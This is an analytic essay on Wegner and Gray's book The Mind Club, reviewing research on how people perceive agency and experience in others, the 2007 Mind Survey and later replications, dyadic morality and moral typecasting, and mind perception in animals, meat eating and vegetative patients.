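# The Mind Club (2016) by Daniel Wegner and Kurt Gray: how people decide who has a mind

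## The book and the survey it rests on

*The Mind Club: Who Thinks, What Feels, and Why It Matters* is a popular psychology book by Daniel Wegner, a social psychologist at Harvard University, and his former doctoral student Kurt Gray. Viking published it in March 2016, when Gray was teaching at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. It is about how people decide which beings have minds. The "club" is all beings that can think and feel, and Wegner and Gray argue that, for practical purposes, a being belongs to it when others see it as having a mind.

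The book starts from an old problem in philosophy, which is that a person knows only her own pain directly. She has to infer a friend's pain from his wince, his description of it or a scan of his brain. In a theoretical paper that preceded the book, Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) called other minds "ultimately inaccessible" and concluded that their existence is a matter of perception. Gray expressed the same idea in UNC Research's *Welcome to the Mind Club* (2016), where he described a mind as "a gift given by the person who perceives it".

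That conclusion goes further than the premise. If nobody can inspect another mind, people have only their judgments to go on, and those judgments will shape how they treat one another, their animals and their machines. But the judgments could still be right or wrong, because a being that everyone takes for mindless could still be in pain. Gray seems to accept this. On The Psychology Podcast's *Minds and Morality* (2016), he said that there is an objective fact about whether a pet can be embarrassed, then returned to perception as the book's subject. The book's experiments examine what people perceive and don't settle which beings have minds.

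Psychologists call this kind of judgment *mind perception*. It means judging that a being can think or feel, whether or not it can. Wegner and Gray sort the perceived capacities into two groups. *Agency* is the perceived capacity to plan, remember, control oneself and act. *Experience* is the perceived capacity to feel things such as hunger, pain, fear or joy. In the book's terms, a *thinking doer* is a being that people see as high in agency and low in experience, such as a corporation or God. A *vulnerable feeler* is one that people see as feeling a great deal and doing little, such as a baby or a puppy. A *cryptomind* is a being whose mind is hard to confirm or rule out. These terms all describe how a being looks to others, so a corporation "has agency" in the book's sense if people think of it as planning and acting.

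### How the book was written

Gray joined Wegner's laboratory in 2004 to study free will, then Wegner's main subject. He moved to mind perception because of the moral questions it raised. Wegner planned to write a book on mind perception by himself. According to UNC Research, he had just finished drafting the proposal in 2010 when he learned that he had ALS (amyotrophic lateral sclerosis), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. He asked Gray to finish the book if he could not.

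Wegner's disease progressed faster than either man had hoped. Gray told The Psychology Podcast that Wegner wrote the first chapter and a little of the second, commented on the chapter about machines, and heard Gray's plans for the others. Wegner died in 2013, and Gray took about three more years to finish the book. Most of the text is therefore Gray's, though he maintains that much of it is as Wegner would have written it, "down to the weird jokes". While writing, he kept asking himself what Wegner would have wanted to say, which is an example of perceiving the mind of a dead person, the subject of one of the chapters.

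The book has ten chapters: "Welcome to the Club", "The Animal", "The Machine", "The Patient", "The Enemy", "The Silent", "The Group", "The Dead", "God" and "The Self". The first is an introduction, and each of the next eight covers one kind of cryptomind. "The Silent" is about people who cannot express themselves. The last chapter covers what social psychologists have found about how poorly people know themselves. Gray told the podcast that some reviewers saw almost two different books, nine chapters on cryptic minds and then one on the self, and he did not dispute this much. He called the last chapter a brief, fun summary of modern social psychology, and connected it to the rest by arguing that people perceive the self too.

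Reviewers in the general press liked the book. Kirkus Reviews praised its "complex science lightly delivered" but found the approach "a touch softer" than the hard-core neuroscience of a writer like Antonio Damasio. That is accurate but a weak criticism, since brain data could not show how people judge a corporation or a ghost. Kirkus also presented Wegner as the author and Gray as his assistant, which nearly reverses their roles in the writing. Publishers Weekly called the book "very thoughtful" and spent about a third of its review on the self, the subject of a chapter that struck some reviewers as almost a second book. Scientific American's *Mini Reviews* gave it one descriptive paragraph.

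Other praise survives mainly in excerpts chosen by the publisher, which are a poor guide to a reviewer's overall opinion. Penguin's page for *The Mind Club* quotes The Wall Street Journal's reviewer calling it "compelling, and so beautifully written", and Penguin Random House quotes New Scientist calling it a "witty, quirky and insightful" page-turner. The reviews in Kirkus, Publishers Weekly and Scientific American did not discuss the evidence for the book's central idea, that people see minds along two dimensions. Psychologists have since argued a good deal about that evidence.

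### The 2007 Mind Survey

The evidence comes from "Dimensions of Mind Perception" (2007), a one-page article in *Science* by Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner, all then at Harvard. Researchers had generally assumed that people judge how much mind a being has on a single scale, but nobody had tested whether one scale was enough.

The three psychologists ran a survey on a public website that showed visitors 13 characters, each with a photograph and a short description. Seven were living humans: a seven-week-old fetus, a five-month-old baby, a five-year-old girl, an adult woman, an adult man, a man in a persistent vegetative state (who, after severe brain damage, sleeps and wakes but shows no sign of awareness), and the respondent. The others were a frog, a family dog, a wild chimpanzee, a woman who had recently died, God, and Kismet, a robot built to interact socially with people.

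Each visitor chose one question and answered it for all 78 possible pairs of the 13 characters. Someone who had picked pain, for example, would see the girl beside the chimpanzee and mark on a five-point scale which was more capable of feeling physical or emotional pain. Eighteen questions concerned mental capacities. Another six asked for personal judgments, such as which character the respondent would rather save or would find it more painful to harm. The researchers used these six to connect perceived minds with morality. In all, 2,040 people completed 2,399 surveys, about 100 for each question.

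The researchers averaged the answers into one score for each character on each capacity, which gave them a grid with 13 rows for the characters and 18 columns for the capacities. They then ran a factor analysis, a method for finding the smallest set of underlying scales from which one could roughly rebuild the whole grid. For example, if the hunger and fear columns put the characters in almost the same order, a single scale can replace both with little loss.

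The analysis gives each capacity a *loading* on each scale, which is the correlation between the capacity and the scale. It also gives each scale an *eigenvalue*, which measures how much of the variation in the grid the scale accounts for. Each capacity contributes one unit of variation, so the 18 capacities contribute 18 units in total. A common rule of thumb is to keep a scale if its eigenvalue is above 1, meaning that it accounts for more variation than a single capacity does.

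Two scales met the criterion, and Gray and colleagues named them Experience and Agency. Experience had an eigenvalue of 15.85 and explained 88% of the variance, while Agency had an eigenvalue of 1.46 and explained 8%. Eleven capacities were grouped under Experience and seven under Agency. The loadings below are a selection from the paper's supplement.

| Capacity | Experience | Agency |
|---|---|---|
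| Hunger | .97 | .15 |
| Pain | .89 | .41 |
| Consciousness | .71 | .69 |
| Joy | .67 | .60 |
| Thought | .68 | .73 |
| Planning | .55 | .82 |
| Morality | .35 | .93 |
| Self-control | .18 | .97 |

The authors then plotted the characters on the two scales. The adults, including the respondent, scored high on both. The baby scored high on Experience and low on Agency, and God scored the reverse. Kismet had very little Experience and a modest amount of Agency, while the fetus and the vegetative patient scored near the bottom on both. A single scale from no mind to full mind might have placed God and the baby close together, but using two scales separates them. Gray told the podcast that there are "two mind clubs", one for thinking and one for feeling.

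### How firm the two dimensions are

The published loadings imply that Experience and Agency each account for about 48% of the variance, although the figures of 88% and 8% make Agency look unimportant. Squaring a loading gives the share of a capacity's variance that a scale accounts for, and adding up the squares for all 18 capacities gives the scale's overall share. The figures of 88% and 8% must describe the scales before *rotation*, a standard step in which the analyst turns the axes so that each capacity lines up with one of them as closely as possible. Rotation changes how the variance is divided between the scales but not the total they account for.

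So the 88% reflects something more like how much mind people see in a character overall than feeling in particular. On that measure a frog scores low and an adult scores high, for almost any capacity one could name. The contrast between doing and feeling accounts for another 8%, which is a small share, though a few characters, above all God and the baby, differ mainly in that respect.

The table shows a further weakness, which is that about half of the 18 capacities load heavily on both scales. Hunger and self-control each load mainly on one, but consciousness loads .71 on one and .69 on the other. Thought, which seems to belong under Agency, loads .73 there and .68 on Experience. Thirteen characters are also very few for an analysis of 18 capacities, since each correlation rests on 13 points and one unusual character, such as God, can shift it.

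The descriptions may also have influenced people's answers. Respondents read that the vegetative patient did not appear to communicate or make purposeful movements, and that many people regard God as the ultimate source of knowledge, power and love. Given those descriptions, the patient's low Agency score and God's high one are unsurprising.

The respondents were 30 years old on average, 78% were white, and 70% were Christian. Their backgrounds made some difference to their answers. Gray and colleagues divided the sample into two groups in nine different ways, using traits such as sex, age, religion and politics, and compared the two groups' scores for every character. Of the 234 comparisons, 23 were statistically significant, compared with about 12 expected by chance. People with a stronger belief in an afterlife saw more Agency in God and less in most of the living characters.

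Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), at Stanford University, answered some of these worries and raised a larger one. In *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, they first repeated the original survey with 248 American adults, cutting the descriptions down to bare labels such as "green frog". The same two dimensions appeared, explaining 42% and 39% of the variance after rotation, so the long descriptions had not produced them. The researchers contrast these shares with the original 88% and 8%, but the loadings suggest that the two studies agree. Pride, embarrassment, personality and rage moved from Experience to Agency, which is unsurprising because they had loaded on both.

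Weisman and colleagues worried more about the task itself. Each respondent in the 2007 survey compared characters on a single capacity for the whole session, which is a good way to learn how people rank beings but an indirect way to learn how they think the parts of a mind fit together. In Weisman and colleagues' main studies, each person instead rated one or two beings on 40 capacities, using a scale from 0 to 6. The first study used a beetle and a robot because people disagree about what those can do, and the researchers wanted to see which capacities went together when opinions differed. The second study repeated the first. In the third, each participant rated the beetle and the robot side by side, and in the fourth, 431 people each rated one of 21 entities, from a stapler to an adult human.

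All four studies produced three components. The first, which the authors called *body*, covered hunger, pain, tiredness and fear, and accounted for 35–40% of the variance. *Heart* covered embarrassment, pride, guilt, self-restraint and telling right from wrong (26–31%), and *mind* covered memory, seeing, hearing, making choices and working toward a goal (16–20%). Agency was split between two components, with self-restraint and morality in *heart* and memory, communication and goals in *mind*. Experience was also split. Participants readily granted that a robot could see things and sense temperatures, which are experiences of a sort, but denied that it could tell right from wrong.

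To find out why the two tasks give different answers, Weisman and colleagues ran one more study, in which 549 people compared the original 13 characters on all 40 capacities. Two dimensions appeared again, so the longer list had not caused the difference, and they concluded that the design had. They are probably right, but the study brought back the old task and the old characters together, so it cannot separate their effects. The main studies had left out God and the dead woman, whom people credit with doing more than feeling, and without them there is less difference between doing and feeling to detect.

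Malle (2019), in *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, also found three dimensions. Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, objected that some capacities load on both scales and that Agency mixes planning and self-control with memory and the ability to recognise emotions. In his first study, 148 students each rated one of 16 agents, among them a city council and a large company, on 28 capacities. To decide how many components to keep, he used a stricter method than the eigenvalue rule. This method shuffles the data many times and keeps only the components that are larger than those from the shuffled data.

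Three components remained: *affect* (hunger, pain, joy, anger), *moral and mental regulation* (values, shame, deliberating, choosing) and *reality interaction* (perceiving, remembering, communicating). Affect is close to the old Experience, and the other two divide the old Agency. The pattern held with 54 capacities and 415 people. But when Malle asked which capacities people would *want* a robot to have, five components gave the clearest result, which suggests that the number depends partly on why someone is thinking about a mind.

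Tzelios, Williams and colleagues (2022) make the case for a single dimension in *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception*. They had students rate 40 to 43 entities, a much wider range than in any earlier study, including a rock, a virus, Google, a university and the United Nations. Every student rated every entity on every capacity, and the researchers applied nine rules for deciding how many components to keep. All nine rules supported keeping one component in two of the four studies, and eight did in the other two. That component explained 80–85% of the variance.

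This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because before rotation the largest component in the 2007 data explained 88% of the variance. Both teams found one large component and a small remainder, and they disagree about whether the remainder counts. Tzelios and colleagues used only six capacities in three of their studies and nine in the other, a limit they acknowledge. A component with 8% of the variance has an eigenvalue of 1.46 when there are 18 capacities and about 0.5 when there are six, so the rule used in 2007 would keep it in the first case and reject it in the second. Tzelios and colleagues used nine other rules, but any second component is hard to detect with only six capacities. Including chairs, rocks and bacteria in the list also increases the variation along the scale from no mind to full mind.

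Their results also show what a single scale leaves out. In the ranking from their last study, God comes just below the United Nations, and both come below a cockroach. The ranking makes sense as an average, since people think a cockroach gets hungry and God does not. But it plainly misses part of how people regard God, which a separate score for Agency would capture.

None of these samples is much evidence about people outside a few rich countries. Tzelios and colleagues report that when Weisman and others later asked people in several cultures about 23 capacities, the three-part structure held in the United States but fitted less well elsewhere. The number of dimensions remains unsettled, and *The Mind Club* is too confident if read as an account of how people divide up mental life. Most of its argument depends only on the weaker claim that people will credit one being with plans but no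 feelings, and another with feelings but no plans. The comparisons between characters support this claim, and other researchers who repeated them got similar results.

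## How seeing a mind leads to moral concern

*The Mind Club* connects the two kinds of perceived mind with two roles in morality. When people think a being can plan and control itself, they treat it as a *moral agent*, a being that can do right or wrong and is responsible for it. When they think a being can feel, they treat it as a *moral patient*, a being whose treatment matters morally. People understand a wrong as an agent harming a patient. This theory is called *dyadic morality*, after the Greek word for two.

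Most adults can be either moral agents or moral patients. A puppy is only a patient, because people protect it from harm but don't blame it for injustice. A corporation is mainly an agent. Gray told The Psychology Podcast that blame depends more on the thinking behind an action than on the action itself. His example was a sleepwalker who killed his father-in-law. Everyone agreed that the man had done it, but no one thought he was responsible.

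### The evidence from the survey

In their 2007 survey, Gray and colleagues asked respondents which of two characters would deserve more punishment if both had caused a person's death. Across the 13 characters, the answers correlated 0.82 with Agency and 0.22 with Experience. The researchers also asked which character respondents would find it more painful to harm. Those answers correlated 0.85 with Experience and 0.26 with Agency.

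The difference between the two correlations was statistically significant in both cases. With only 13 characters, though, a correlation of 0.22 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.7 by the standard formula. The survey therefore supports the claim that agency matters more than experience for punishment, but it doesn't show that experience is irrelevant.

These are also correlations between average scores. They show that people are generally reluctant to harm the characters that people generally credit with feeling. They can't show that someone who sees more feeling in a dog cares more about it, or that seeing the feeling causes the concern. People might care about babies for some other reason and then credit them with richer feelings. A later study compared individuals. Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) report in *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality* that people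 who scored higher on a psychopathy questionnaire saw less experience in adults, children and animals. That is still a correlation, but it is some evidence that perception and callousness are linked in individuals.

The question about harm measured how much hurting a character would distress the respondent, which is not quite the same as believing that the character has rights. Gray, Young and Waytz nevertheless describe the respondents as judging which beings deserved moral rights.

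The other four judgments fit the two roles less neatly. How much respondents liked a character, wanted to save it from destruction, wanted to make it happy and believed it had a soul all correlated with both dimensions, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.72. Wanting to save someone is surely a kind of moral concern, so perceived agency seems to bring some concern too. Theriault and Young, in *Taking an "Intentional Stance" on Moral Psychology*, discuss work by Sytsma and Machery, who argue that people grant a being moral standing only if it has both agency and experience. Agency alone seems to bring little concern. Theriault and Young point out that a chess player attributes goals to a computer but wouldn't mind turning it into a toaster. Perhaps agency adds to people's concern for a being only if they already think it can feel.

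### Moral typecasting

Adults score high on both dimensions in the survey, so seeing agency in someone need not mean seeing less experience. But Gray and Wegner (2009) proposed in *Moral Typecasting* that in moral situations, people who see more of one in someone tend to see less of the other. After a theft, for example, people tend to keep seeing one person as the thief and the other as the victim. Someone who does great good or great evil comes to seem less able to suffer, and someone who suffers comes to seem less responsible.

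To reconcile this with the survey, Gray and Wegner rotated its two axes by 45 degrees. One axis now measures how much mind a being has overall, and the other runs from agency to experience. These new axes are close to the survey's unrotated result, so typecasting concerns the contrast between doing and feeling, which accounts for much less of the variation than overall mind does.

In their simplest experiment, 69 people read that Sam pushed a tray of glasses off a table and a shard cut Roger's leg. Each was either 5 or 25 years old. On seven-point scales, participants held the adult more responsible than the child for the same act (5.29 against 3.86) and thought the child felt more pain from the same cut (5.76 against 4.63). Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment with 8,002 people as part of *Many Labs 2*, a project that retested 28 published findings with large samples. The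 difference in responsibility was slightly larger than before, and the difference in pain was somewhat smaller but still substantial.

The result is solid but weak evidence for typecasting, because people could believe both that children have little self-control and that they are delicate without either belief causing the other. Gray and Wegner recognised this limitation and ran further experiments in which they changed only one thing about a person.

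In one of these, 50 people read about two employees who walked out of a meeting to protest against a new chief executive's plan to scrap environmental policies. Jeffrey led the walkout and Michael followed. Participants then judged which man would feel more pain from scalding coffee, on a scale from 1 (definitely Michael) to 7 (definitely Jeffrey). The average was 3.16, below the midpoint of 4, so they thought that Jeffrey, who deserved more praise, would feel less pain. When Jeffrey led a polluting scheme, the average was 3.64. Sensitivity to pain also affected judgments of responsibility. When 78 people read that Jeffrey was genetically less sensitive to pain than Michael and that the two had stolen a car together, they held Jeffrey slightly more responsible (4.41). All three averages are less than one point from the midpoint, but these studies are better evidence of cause and effect than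 the comparison between adults and children.

In one experiment, 83 people divided three imaginary pills between pairs of people. Half were told the pills caused brief pain, and half were told they caused pleasure. Participants gave more pain and less pleasure to Mother Teresa and the Dalai Lama than to a teacher and a radiology technician. One participant reasoned that the Dalai Lama, after everything he had achieved, could "take the pain". But the instructions had reminded everyone that some people are more sensitive than others, so the study doesn't show how often people would reason this way unprompted.

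Suppose a piece of glass cuts a child and the chief executive of a large company equally deeply. According to the theory, people see the child mainly as a feeler, so they think the cut hurts the child more and are angrier at whoever caused it. They see the executive mainly as a planner and assume he can bear the pain. Gray told The Psychology Podcast that people are incensed when someone harms babies or puppies but "don't really get upset when CEOs get injured". If the child and the executive had each broken the glass and hurt someone else, people would blame the executive more.

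Gray and Wegner's own results complicate the example, because agency reduced perceived pain only when it was moral. When Jeffrey persuaded Michael to leave a restaurant without paying, participants thought Jeffrey would feel less pain from a fall. When he persuaded Michael to book certain flights, they saw no difference. In another study, participants thought a self-made chief executive was more likely to be murdered than a nursing-home worker who secretly enjoyed hurting people. So an executive's power and planning make him seem insensitive to pain only if people also hold him responsible for something good or bad, such as laying off workers.

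Later findings only partly fit the theory. If people typecast wrongdoers as agents, they should credit them with rationality and self-control. But in the six studies of *Perceiving the agency of harmful agents*, participants saw less agency in people who did harm, even after the researchers controlled for how likeable those people were. Part of the conflict arises because Gray and Wegner mostly measured moral agency by blame and intention, and one can blame a murderer fully and still think he lacks self-control. The book uses "agency" for both kinds of judgment, but these studies suggest that one can be high when the other is low.

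Typecasting also implies that victims should seem less capable of doing either good or evil. *Virtuous victims* (2021) reports 17 experiments with 9,676 participants, who often judged victims of wrongdoing to be more virtuous than other people. But participants did not expect the victims to behave any better, so the results only partly conflict with typecasting.

### When harm makes people see a mind

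Moral judgment can also lead people to perceive a mind, as Ward, Olsen and Wegner (2013) found in *The Harm-Made Mind*. In one experiment, some participants read about a nurse who deliberately unplugged the food supply of a patient in a persistent vegetative state, while others read that she did her job as usual. According to the Association for Psychological Science, those who read about the harm attributed more mind to the patient. Across four experiments, the researchers found the same effect for vegetative patients, robots and corpses. Their explanation is that people think of a wrong as having both a wrongdoer and a victim, so when someone does wrong, they assume that someone must suffer it.

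Harm leads people to see more mind in victims who seem to have little or none, but a fifth experiment found the opposite for a victim who was plainly conscious. According to Live Science, participants who read that a woman named Sharon had been physically abused by her boss saw her as less aware and less able to feel pain than did those who read a version without the abuse. Older research on dehumanization likewise found that people deny mental states to those they or their group have harmed.

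These results make the survey harder to interpret. If moral judgment can change how much experience people perceive, the 0.85 correlation between perceived experience and reluctance to harm may arise partly because people perceive more experience in those they already care about.

### Whether every wrong involves a victim

Gray, Young and Waytz argue that people understand *all* wrongs as an intentional agent causing a patient to suffer, which is a much stronger claim than saying that perceived minds influence moral judgment. They call this pattern a *template*, meaning a typical example rather than a strict definition. Most people picture a dog with fur and a tail, for example, though some dogs lack one or the other. But a template allows exceptions, and at one point they make the milder claim that the pattern fits "the majority of moral situations".

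Moral pluralists reject the stronger claim. The best known is Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist whose moral foundations theory separates concerns about harm and fairness from concerns about loyalty, authority and purity. People condemn flag burning, disobedience and consensual incest, which may have no victim. Klein and colleagues confirmed the political differences that pluralists describe. In their study of 6,966 people, those on the right considered loyalty, authority and purity more relevant to morality than those on the left did, though the difference was about half the size first reported.

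Gray, Young and Waytz accept that these concerns differ on the surface, but argue that people see a victim in all of them. When Gray and a colleague asked participants about violations of all five kinds, participants, including conservatives, reported victims for each. In another study, participants read about someone burning a flag and then rated how much it hurts to cut a finger or stub a toe. The more immoral they thought the burning was, the more painful they rated the injuries. Their ratings of disgusting foods showed no such link, so general bad feeling probably doesn't explain the result. It is still a correlation, and people who condemn flag burning may think about pain differently from others.

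When about 100 people had to name one immoral act, 51% named killing, rape or another direct harm. This is good evidence that harm is the most typical wrong, but it doesn't show that the remaining wrongs are really harms too.

A harder case for the theory is *moral dumbfounding*, in which people continue to condemn an act after an interviewer has ruled out every harm they mention. Haidt's example is incest between siblings who use protection and enjoy it. Gray, Young and Waytz suggest that people may still sense harm after agreeing that there is none, just as a visitor on a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon may know she is safe and still be afraid. That is plausible, but a participant's denial of harm then no longer counts against the theory, so supporters need some other way to detect the sense of harm. As one such test, they offer evidence that people recognised the word "harmful" faster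 after reading "impure" or "disloyal" than they recognised those words after reading "harmful". This shows that the ideas are associated, but it falls well short of showing that one explains the other.

The reply about honor killing is less convincing. A family that kills a daughter after she has been raped, and celebrates, seems to ignore the obvious victim. Gray, Young and Waytz answer that the family stops seeing her as having a mind. In their account, it sees her as spiritually damaged and as a threat to its finances, because she can no longer marry. They may be right about some families, but if a theory can count either the woman or her killers as the victim, it is hard to think of a case that would contradict it.

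Some studies also indicate that people give less weight to intention when they judge impure acts than when they judge harmful ones, which would suggest that the two judgments involve different kinds of moral thinking. *Reexamining different roles of intent across moral domains* (2026) raises the possibility that the difference comes from the examples used in these studies. The impure acts may also be stranger than the harmful ones, differ from them in severity, or affect only the person who does them, and controlling for these features could shrink or remove the difference.

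Another objection is that people's concern for a being depends on more than its mind. In four studies of attitudes to animals, *Cruel nature* (Piazza, Landy and Goodwin, 2014) found that people grant less moral standing to a species they consider harmful. They responded to the animal's disposition rather than its ability to act on it, and cared mainly about danger to humans. The effect was independent of how much people thought the animal could feel, so it can't be explained by typecasting, in which a dangerous animal is seen as an agent and so seems less able to suffer. The finding counts against the idea that perceived experience alone determines who matters, though people may still understand each wrong as a harm.

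Gray restated the theory for a wider audience in *Outraged* (2025). He argues that liberals and conservatives have the same moral mind, concerned with protecting themselves and the vulnerable, but disagree about who the real victim is. *Outrage Explained*, in Endeavors, gives the example of abortion, where one side wants to protect potential life and the other the rights and safety of women. The book adds an evolutionary explanation. According to Publishers Weekly's summary, humans spent most of their history in fear of physical danger and so evolved minds that readily find threats, which might now be wealth inequality for one person and gun restrictions for another.

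Arnold Kling objected in a review for Econlib that reducing morality to the prevention of harm produces "a tautology, not a theory". If "harm" covers injury, offence to God and damage to a nation's traditions, then "harmful" means nearly the same as "wrong". This is the most serious criticism of dyadic morality, and it also applies to the 2012 paper, which counts "spiritual destruction" as suffering. It only partly applies to the flag-burning study, because a stubbed toe is a harm in the ordinary sense. The theory would be stronger if its supporters said in advance which perceived injuries count as harm.

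In *Outraged*, Gray suggests that opponents try to understand what the other side fears. A supporter of gun rights might, for example, listen to someone who has lost a relative to a shooting. That could help even if some moral concerns have nothing to do with harm.

### Perceived minds and moral worth

All of this research concerns whom people care about, and it can't settle who deserves care. If hurting a being is wrong because the being suffers, then its suffering matters whether or not anyone notices it.

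Gray's statements seem to conflict on whether a mind depends on being perceived. He called a mind a gift from the person who perceives it, which suggests that a being without perceivers has no mind. But he also told The Psychology Podcast that perceiving a mind a certain way "doesn't mean that that's true". He said a chief executive who looks cold and calculating may really be caring and very sensitive to criticism.

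The two statements are consistent if the gift is recognition. Perceivers decide whether to treat someone as a member of the mind club, and that decision has large consequences for how the person lives. The statements conflict only if the gift is the mind itself, because then the executive could not have a hidden sensitivity that nobody had given him.

Gray's research also requires the more modest reading. Ward, Olsen and Wegner call it an error to see more mind in a corpse because someone has harmed it, which it can be only if there is a fact to be wrong about. The same applies to dehumanization. Gray, Young and Waytz cite a study of prison staff in which executioners dehumanized inmates more than guards or support staff did, perhaps to justify their part in the killing. If perception created minds, the executioners would need no justification, because they would have removed the victim's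 mind by ceasing to see it.

Gray and Schein (2012), in *Two minds vs two philosophies*, call questions about other minds "ultimately unanswerable", but add that people's perceptions generally agree with objective tests of mental abilities. The first claim is too strong for abilities such as memory, which researchers can test. It is more plausible for feelings, though evidence from behaviour and the nervous system can still make some answers more likely than others. Even if scientists could list every being that feels, people would still have to argue about whether feeling is what entitles a being to protection, because surveys can show that most people think it is but not whether they are right.

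## Animals, vegetative patients, the dead and God

### Animals

If people's moral concern for an animal depends on how much they think it can feel, the cleverest animals won't necessarily get the most protection. In an example quoted by Kirkus Reviews, Wegner and Gray say that people protect kittens more than crows "despite the fact that corvids are much smarter". Unlike a crow, a kitten looks soft and helpless, rather like a baby.

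Gray gave a cruder example on The Psychology Podcast. Most people would be outraged if someone had sex with a puppy, but would mainly find it weird if someone tried it with a hammerhead shark. Gray's explanation is that the puppy seems vulnerable, whereas the shark is likely to hurt the person. Consent doesn't explain the difference, because neither animal can give it. These examples are illustrations, not experiments, and people may also favour kittens and puppies because they keep them as pets.

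People also judge an animal's mind partly by how much the animal resembles a human. Gray told UNC Research that people "see animals through human lenses" and that when they try to imagine being a gorilla, they only imagine themselves in a gorilla's place. This should make it easier to believe that an ape with an expressive face has feelings than that a fish does, regardless of what the fish actually feels.

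In May 2016 a three-year-old boy climbed into the enclosure of Harambe, a 450-pound gorilla at the Cincinnati Zoo, and zookeepers shot the gorilla to save the boy. In Gray's analysis, people saw both the boy and the gorilla as vulnerable feelers and the zookeepers as thinking doers. People who condemned the shooting emphasised the gorilla's vulnerability, and people who defended it emphasised the boy's.

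This explains why the decision upset so many people and why they argued about the zookeepers' conduct. It doesn't explain why anyone would put the boy first, since both victims could feel. Gray's analysis also leaves out the danger. Those who defended the shooting presumably also saw a dangerous animal, and participants in *Cruel nature* granted such animals less moral standing.

People's own interests also affect how much mind they see in an animal. In *Don't Mind Meat?*, Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues (2012) had 71 Australian students rate 32 animals on ten capacities from the 2007 survey, such as pain, fear and planning. They left out eight vegetarians. The more mind students saw in an animal, the less willing they were to eat it (a correlation of −0.42) and the more wrong they thought eating it would be (0.80). The ten capacities formed a single scale for each animal, so the study can't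 show whether feeling matters more than thinking.

*Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food* (Jacobs, Wang and colleagues, 2024) repeated the study with 959 American meat eaters and found almost the same correlations, −0.45 and 0.83. Those correlations come from comparing one animal with another. When the researchers compared individual people, those who generally saw more mind in animals were hardly less willing to eat them (−0.06) and only somewhat more inclined to think it wrong (0.24). Perceived mind therefore helps to predict which animals meat eaters will eat, but not how willing a particular person is to eat animals.

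People might eat certain animals because they see little mind in them, or eating the animals might lead people to see less mind in them. To test the second possibility, Bastian and colleagues showed 66 meat-eating students a cow and a sheep. They said one would move to another paddock to graze and the other would go to an abattoir. Students rated the animal bound for slaughter as having slightly less mind (4.08 versus 4.30 on a seven-point scale).

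Jacobs and colleagues found a similar difference (4.66 against 4.81). But both teams always showed the grazing animal first, so ratings might have drifted downward for some other reason. Tan, Bastian and Smillie (2024), in *Meating of the Minds*, varied the order and still found a difference of 0.20, which makes that explanation unlikely. The effect seems to be real but small.

Bastian and colleagues' third study is better evidence of a motive. All 120 participants wrote an essay about how beef or lamb reaches the supermarket. Some expected to eat that meat afterwards and others expected to eat apples, and both foods were on the table as they wrote. The average rating of the animal's mind fell from 4.31 to 4.03 among those expecting meat, but barely changed among those expecting apples (4.40 to 4.38). Both groups had thought about meat production, so the prospect of eating the animal probably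 caused the drop.

The researchers attribute this to *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of acting against one's own beliefs. People can relieve it by deciding that the animal has less of a mind. The evidence that this makes them feel better is weaker. Participants whose ratings fell further reported slightly less negative emotion (−0.19), but Tan and colleagues found no significant link between the two, and Jacobs and colleagues did not repeat the third study.

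In the case of meat, the way people treat an animal seems to affect how much mind they perceive in it. If someone about to eat beef believes that cows feel little, their belief is therefore poor evidence of what cows feel.

### Vegetative patients

Gray, Knickman and Wegner (2011) claimed in *More Dead than Dead* that people see less mind in a patient in a persistent vegetative state than in a dead person. In their first experiment, participants read about David, who had a car accident and either recovered, died or entered a vegetative state. They then rated six statements, including that David has a personality and that he knows right from wrong, from −3 (strong disagreement) to 3 (strong agreement). David scored higher when he had died than when he was in a vegetative state.

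In a second experiment, some participants read a version that drew attention to David's corpse. The non-religious among them did not attribute less mind to the vegetative David than to the corpse. In a third, participants who imagined themselves in the accident attributed less mind to themselves in a vegetative state than in death, and judged the vegetative state to be worse. The researchers concluded that many people implicitly believe in an afterlife or in a mind separate from the body.

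Gomes, Parrott and Shepherd (2016), in *More Dead than Dead?*, found two problems. Participants read that David's "entire brain was destroyed" except for the part that kept him breathing, which largely answers the questions about his mind. The questions also didn't specify a time. Someone who has just finished *Anna Karenina* and is asked whether Anna loves her son will think of the whole novel rather than answer no on the grounds that she is dead by the end. Participants may likewise have been describing David as he was when alive.

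Gomes and colleagues therefore added a version of the story without the destroyed brain. In a second study they also began each question with "After his death", "After his accident" or "After his recovery". The table gives the average ratings of David's mind.

| David's condition | Gray, Knickman and Wegner | Gomes and colleagues, original questions | Gomes and colleagues, questions with a time |
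|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered | 1.77 | 2.08 | 2.25 |
| Dead | −0.29 | 0.43 | −1.70 |
| Vegetative, brain destroyed | −1.73 | −1.50 | −2.12 |
| Vegetative, no mention of destruction | not tested | −0.23 | −1.68 |

The original questions produced the original result again. When the questions specified a time, the dead David's score fell by more than two points, and he scored almost the same as the vegetative David in the plainer story. A gap remained for the story with the destroyed brain, but it was not quite statistically significant overall. It was significant among the most religious third of participants, many of whom presumably thought that David's soul had survived. So the claim doesn't hold for people in general.

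Gomes and colleagues did not retest the finding that people consider a vegetative state worse than death. People may think this because they dread years of helplessness or the burden on their families, so the finding doesn't require an unusual view of the mind.

Researchers can also compare what people perceive in these patients with evidence from the brain. In 2006, Adrian Owen and colleagues reported on a woman diagnosed as vegetative. They put her in a functional MRI scanner, which tracks changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity, and asked her to imagine playing tennis or walking through the rooms of her house. Healthy people use different brain areas for the two tasks. *Can she hear me?* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that the woman's brain activity was indistinguishable from that of healthy volunteers. She had apparently understood the instructions and followed them, although she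 could not move.

Doctors call this *cognitive motor dissociation*. Discussing the case on The Psychology Podcast, Gray cautioned that the scanner's signal is so messy that researchers have to repeat a question about fifty times and average the results. That makes conversation impractical, though patients may be able to answer simple yes-or-no questions.

Passing the test is much more informative than failing it. To pass, a patient has to hear the instruction, understand it, remember it and keep imagining for several minutes, and some conscious people can't do all of that. Hawkins describes a patient who failed a similar test, later recovered, and said that she had understood the task and tried to do it.

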